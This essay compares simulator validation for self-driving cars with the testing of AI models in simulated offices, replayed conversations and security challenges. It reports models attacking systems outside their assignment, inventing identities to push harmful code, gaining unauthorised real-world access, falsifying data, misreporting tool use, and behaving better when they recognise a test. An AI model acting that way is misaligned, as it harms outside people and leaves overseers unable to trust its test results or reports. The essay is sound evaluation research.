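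### Process or pass mark

There are three arguments for judging a toolchain by how the manufacturer built, tested and managed it. First, as with medical models, no single tolerance would suit everything a driving simulator may have to reproduce, such as lidar returns in fog, the habits of cyclists in Naples and the grip of worn tyres. Second, manufacturers would be tempted to tune their simulators to a fixed list of tests. Third, some of the worst errors, like the use of Crater on a large block of foam, come from applying a model outside its valid range, and questions about scope and limits can catch them.

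A manufacturer can also add its own quantitative evidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers look away from the road until it asks them to take over. The framework combines engineering judgement with statistical methods for estimating risk. A process-based rule allows work like this, which a regulator would have found hard to specify in advance.

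Critics say the rules leave too much latitude. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the EU's credibility rules general and qualitative, with more attention to compliance than to scientific rigour. It also finds that all five frameworks it compares, including the EU's, were designed for single models and not for several joined together. The braking example is a small case of this problem, since two acceptable errors added up to a wrong verdict. Freyer and Düser raised a similar worry about simulations whose parts come from different specialists.

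Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a comparison with a careful human driver is not enough without objective criteria. It warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. This concern is strongest in the United States, where no authority has to approve the car first.

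Mutual recognition makes the assessor's discretion matter more in Europe and Japan. If one authority accepts a toolchain with a 10% error and another would have insisted on 3%, the first authority's approval still counts in the second one's country, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. When Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive an approval must also meet the competence requirements, the British representative said that the requirements apply only to authorities that grant one. A car may therefore be driven in a country whose authority has not checked the simulation and has no staff who could.

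Regulators know that the texts are unfinished. A British paper from September, listed by the document register GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. The European Commission has listed further work on credibility and testing for the next phase of negotiations. A separate group wants to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules, using the new regulation as its model. At its workshop in May, summarised in UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need, but they concluded that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing.

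I think the critics are right about the parts of a toolchain that are easy to measure. Every manufacturer can measure stopping distance on a track, for example, so there is little reason for each authority to decide separately how closely a simulator must match it. Default tolerances like the FAA's for seats would suit these quantities. Nobody yet knows what the tolerance should be for the behaviour of pedestrians or the look of wet asphalt at night, and an arbitrary one would itself give false confidence. A better protection in those cases is to approve cars for limited areas first and compare the simulator's predictions with what the cars encounter on the road. The new rules already require manufacturers to monitor their cars and report safety events, so much of the data for that comparison should exist.

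## Testing AI models in simulated environments

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt almost any task that people describe to them. Companies now let these models work as agents, which read files, send messages and run programs without a person approving each step. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may delete the wrong folder or send a confidential document to a customer. Developers want to know before release how often a model will make such mistakes, but they can't safely give an untested model access to a real company's email, so they test it in a simulated office.

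In a simulated-environment test, the AI model is real and only its surroundings are simulated, as when engineers put a real car among simulated traffic. Testers therefore do not have to write equations for how the model behaves. The result is still simulated evidence about what the model will do with real users and real files.

### An invented office

Developers fill a simulated computer with invented emails, documents and accounts, then give the AI model a task. Some of the software may work. In other tests, a second AI model simulates the software, so if the tested model requests a web page, the second model writes one. A second model can also simulate the user, as in OpenAI's tests of conversations about self-harm. Because the simulated user reacts to each answer, these tests can reveal failures that a fixed script would miss.

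Developers report their safety tests of a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a typical test of office work. OpenAI gave Astra tasks in simulated email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales applications. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely.

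In an invented example, a user writes "send Martin the new price list". The address book contains two Martins, one at a customer and one at a rival firm, and the shared drive has two price lists, one of which shows the company's profit margins. The model can work out the right recipient and file from earlier emails, or ask. If it sends the margins to the rival, the outcome counts as misaligned because it goes against what the user wanted. OpenAI scores the same kind of mistake.

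OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions for when the model should stop and ask for approval. Users get the policy by default. The table compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
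| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some categories have higher rates than the total, presumably because each covers only the tasks that offered an opportunity for that mistake.

The scores support the claim that Astra causes fewer unwanted outcomes than Sol in tasks like these. Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it, and the second ratio is more relevant to users. But the scores don't show that Astra will go wrong in 3% of real office tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks in which mistakes were likely. When OpenAI tested Astra on coding tasks from its employees' work, its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in only 0.063% of them. The two tests define misbehaviour differently, but the choice of tasks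 probably explains much of the roughly fiftyfold gap.

### No reference office

A test of an AI model, like a ship's bridge simulator, has no single reference system, because people may use the same model to debug a bank's software and to plan a wedding. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so developers rely on proxies.

Two security tests of Astra show how much the choice of proxy matters. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve data called a flag. OpenAI then planted a second flag in nearby equipment that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

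The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra a different simulated challenge. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed and someone had apparently left the internet connection on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. In some, it invented identities to deceive the developers of an open-source project and tried to get them to accept harmful code. Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

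The misbehaviour rate was zero in one test, 12% in another, and 0.4% after a change to the instructions. Each result may be accurate for its scenario. OpenAI acknowledges that a zero on its test provides limited evidence about other tasks, and the AISI result supports this.

### New models every few months

OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and the one for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. American nuclear operators are allowed two years to update a simulator. An AI developer that took that long would still be validating its test environment for a model several generations old.

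Outside testers have even less time. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, so its results apply to the released model only if the final changes did not affect the behaviour it tested. OpenAI also revised some of its alignment tests within three weeks of the release and had to run Astra on the new versions.

A simulated environment can also become less realistic when the AI model being tested improves, whereas a test track stays just as much like a road when engineers improve a car's software. A more capable model may detect that two invented emails contradict each other, or that an obstacle looks planted, when its predecessor didn't. OpenAI says that environments that seemed realistic when testing one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

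### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 by asking AI models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random test transcript and one random real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

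That autumn, Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. By 2026 tests were very easy to distinguish from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were often recognisable by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

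In these experiments, researchers ask a model whether it is looking at a test, so the results don't show that it would think about the question unprompted. To find out whether it would, researchers look at the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The Astra system card reports how often this reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test.

| Setting | Model | Share with signs of awareness |
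|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated repeats of employees' coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated repeats of employees' coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

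These figures are probably minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that, without a change of course, people should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested. That assumption is prudent for handwritten tests, which GPT-5.2 could already identify almost perfectly, but it has less support for tests built from real use, where awareness was much rarer.

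### Behaving differently because of it

A high rate of test awareness doesn't show how inaccurate a test's result is, or even whether it overstates or understates misbehaviour. If a model recognises a test but behaves as it otherwise would have, its awareness doesn't affect the result. But suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every test and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in none of the tests but in 0.95% of real conversations.

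To measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. In 2025, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI altered what models' written reasoning said about being tested. The models covertly broke rules less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more often when it did not. Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity that it associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) conclude in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

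OpenAI has since found a difference in the opposite direction. It compared how models responded to warnings, such as a message denying access, in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI gives no figures, and some of the difference may come from the tasks, which were comparable but not identical. OpenAI thinks the difference depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. A model that takes an exercise to be a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

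Models that did better on the warning test still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore mismeasure how often models misbehave and still rank them roughly correctly. This helps a developer choose between two versions, but it is less useful for deciding whether the better one is safe enough.

AISI faced the same difficulty in interpreting its security test. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked outsiders only when it correctly concluded that they weren't real, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would act toward real systems. AISI didn't yet know whether this was the case and was running more experiments.

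A model that misbehaves only in simulations is still unsafe if it ever mistakes the real world for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In a separate UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

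OpenAI also uses another AI model to look for "oversight gaming", in which reasoning about grading or monitoring seems to have led the tested model to behave well. This is more relevant than counting every mention of a test. But OpenAI acknowledges that the measure doesn't establish causation, because it depends on interpreting what the tested model wrote.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo still drew the most cautious conclusion, that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It cited how often Astra showed awareness of being tested and how little time there had been for testing. The comparison is still encouraging, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would remain in an environment that Astra took to be real.

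### Replaying real conversations

To try to avoid artificial tests, Williams and colleagues started with recent ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted instances of 20 known kinds. The researchers used these counts to forecast how often each kind would occur after release. After release, they applied the same graders to the model's real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

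This resembles post-event testing of nuclear simulators, except that the forecast comes first and the data come from ordinary use. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the real rates, using a method that included a change made since the release. The checks on the earlier releases were retrospective.

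The researchers express each error as the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error of 2× if the real rate is 20 or 5.

| Check | Error |
|---|---|
| Average for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 1.75× |
| Average with older, public conversations instead | 2.44× |
| Largest for GPT-5.4 | 21× |
| Largest for GPT-5.4 if the simulation had matched real operating conditions | About 2.5× |

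If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, an average error of 1.75× means the actual rate might typically be 17.5 or 5.7. That error would be far too large for an aircraft seat, where the usual tolerance is 10%. But it is small enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies from one that occurs once in 1,000, which the office test can't do.

The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the system that produced the simulated replies and the one that served real users. They suspect the main cause was a separate sampling system, and they say they have since addressed the problem.

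The forecasts were better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, they predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases where the researchers could compare them with OpenAI's older method. That method, which uses difficult prompts that had already made models misbehave, was correct in 54%. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation's advantage appeared mainly where rates had changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

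One weakness is that the same graders scored both the forecast and the outcome. If they miss a subtle kind of deception, they will count none in either the simulation or real use, and the forecast will look perfect. An assessor who checks a driving simulation with the manufacturer's own toolchain has the same problem. Using independent graders, or having people read a sample of conversations, would make the check stronger.

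Simulations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. If no failure appeared, the 3/n rule from road testing would give an upper bound of 3 per million, 30 times the true rate. The researchers propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias. That may help with known risks, but old conversations can't represent what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

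The public conversations came from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used them to correctly predict which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Outside testers could use this method without access to a company's private data, though its predictions are still rough.

### Imitating the tools

When OpenAI replays its employees' coding tasks to test an unreleased model, it has another AI model imitate the tools. A chat model only has to write the next reply, but an agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and systems that have changed since the original task. Running the unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

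Williams and colleagues gave this imitator four aids. It could see the results of the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up similar tool calls from other sessions, and read some network services without changing them. To check realism, they showed a judge, also an AI model, a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. With no aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

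The check depends on the judge, which may miss clues that a newer model would notice. OpenAI repeated it for GPT-6 Astra with Sol as the judge, and the simulated version won 42.6% of the time. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, about 13 times the rate in the original sessions. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative because several different models had produced the original sessions. That is reasonable, but comparing two finished transcripts is a different task from working inside the simulation, so the judge's result doesn't cancel the evidence that Astra sometimes recognized the test.

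In this simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In one case, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. With so few flags, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 30% and 70%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning had shown awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but they may have been aware without writing it down.

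Because both models were tested with the same simulated tools, some of the simulator's errors probably affected both and matter less to the comparison. The absolute rate of 0.063% is less reliable than the comparison. OpenAI treats the results as an additional signal about use inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose work is different.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks

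The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers them one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", and will often require developers to assess that risk with methods that are at least state of the art.

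The Code requires evaluations with external validity, meaning that their results should reliably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires developers to draw out a model's full abilities by minimising the risk that it underperforms or deceives its testers, and by matching test conditions to the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it.

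These are the right things to ask for, but the Code doesn't limit how much a model's behaviour after release may differ from its behaviour in a test. The developer has to argue that the match is good enough, as with the credibility of driving toolchains. A published forecast of behaviour after release, followed by a report of its error, would be much better evidence of external validity than a description of how realistic the test environment looks. OpenAI's work shows that developers can produce this evidence, at least for ordinary conversations.

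### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) works much like a safety case, using a chain of claims to conclude that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. One claim is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, points out that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

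In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

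If the reviewers are right, the conclusion depended little on the alignment tests. It would then become less secure with each more capable model, even if the test scores stayed the same. Similarly, an inspector who was not convinced by a crash model might still approve a seat because the aircraft flew too slowly for a dangerous crash.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments. Readers therefore have an independent reading of Anthropic's argument without an independent test of the models behind it.

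Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports that the company accepted in a separate post on test design that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic recommended longer conversations, AI graders that developers have checked against human experts, and published estimates of statistical uncertainty. These would make tests more reliable, but a model can still recognise a precise, well-graded test as a test.

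OpenAI responds to doubts about its tests by combining several methods, so that it doesn't rely on any one of them. It uses fixed tests, observations of real use, and AI "auditors" that search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the environment after each attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Auditing is a good way to discover failures that nobody thought to test for, but the results don't show how often those failures happen, because the auditors are trying to provoke them.

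Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have also promised to let outside "embedded evaluators" work inside them, and that Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first. The companies still have considerable control over what these evaluators see and publish. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should not have such partnerships with the companies they evaluate.

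METR had much better access for its next review, in November, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
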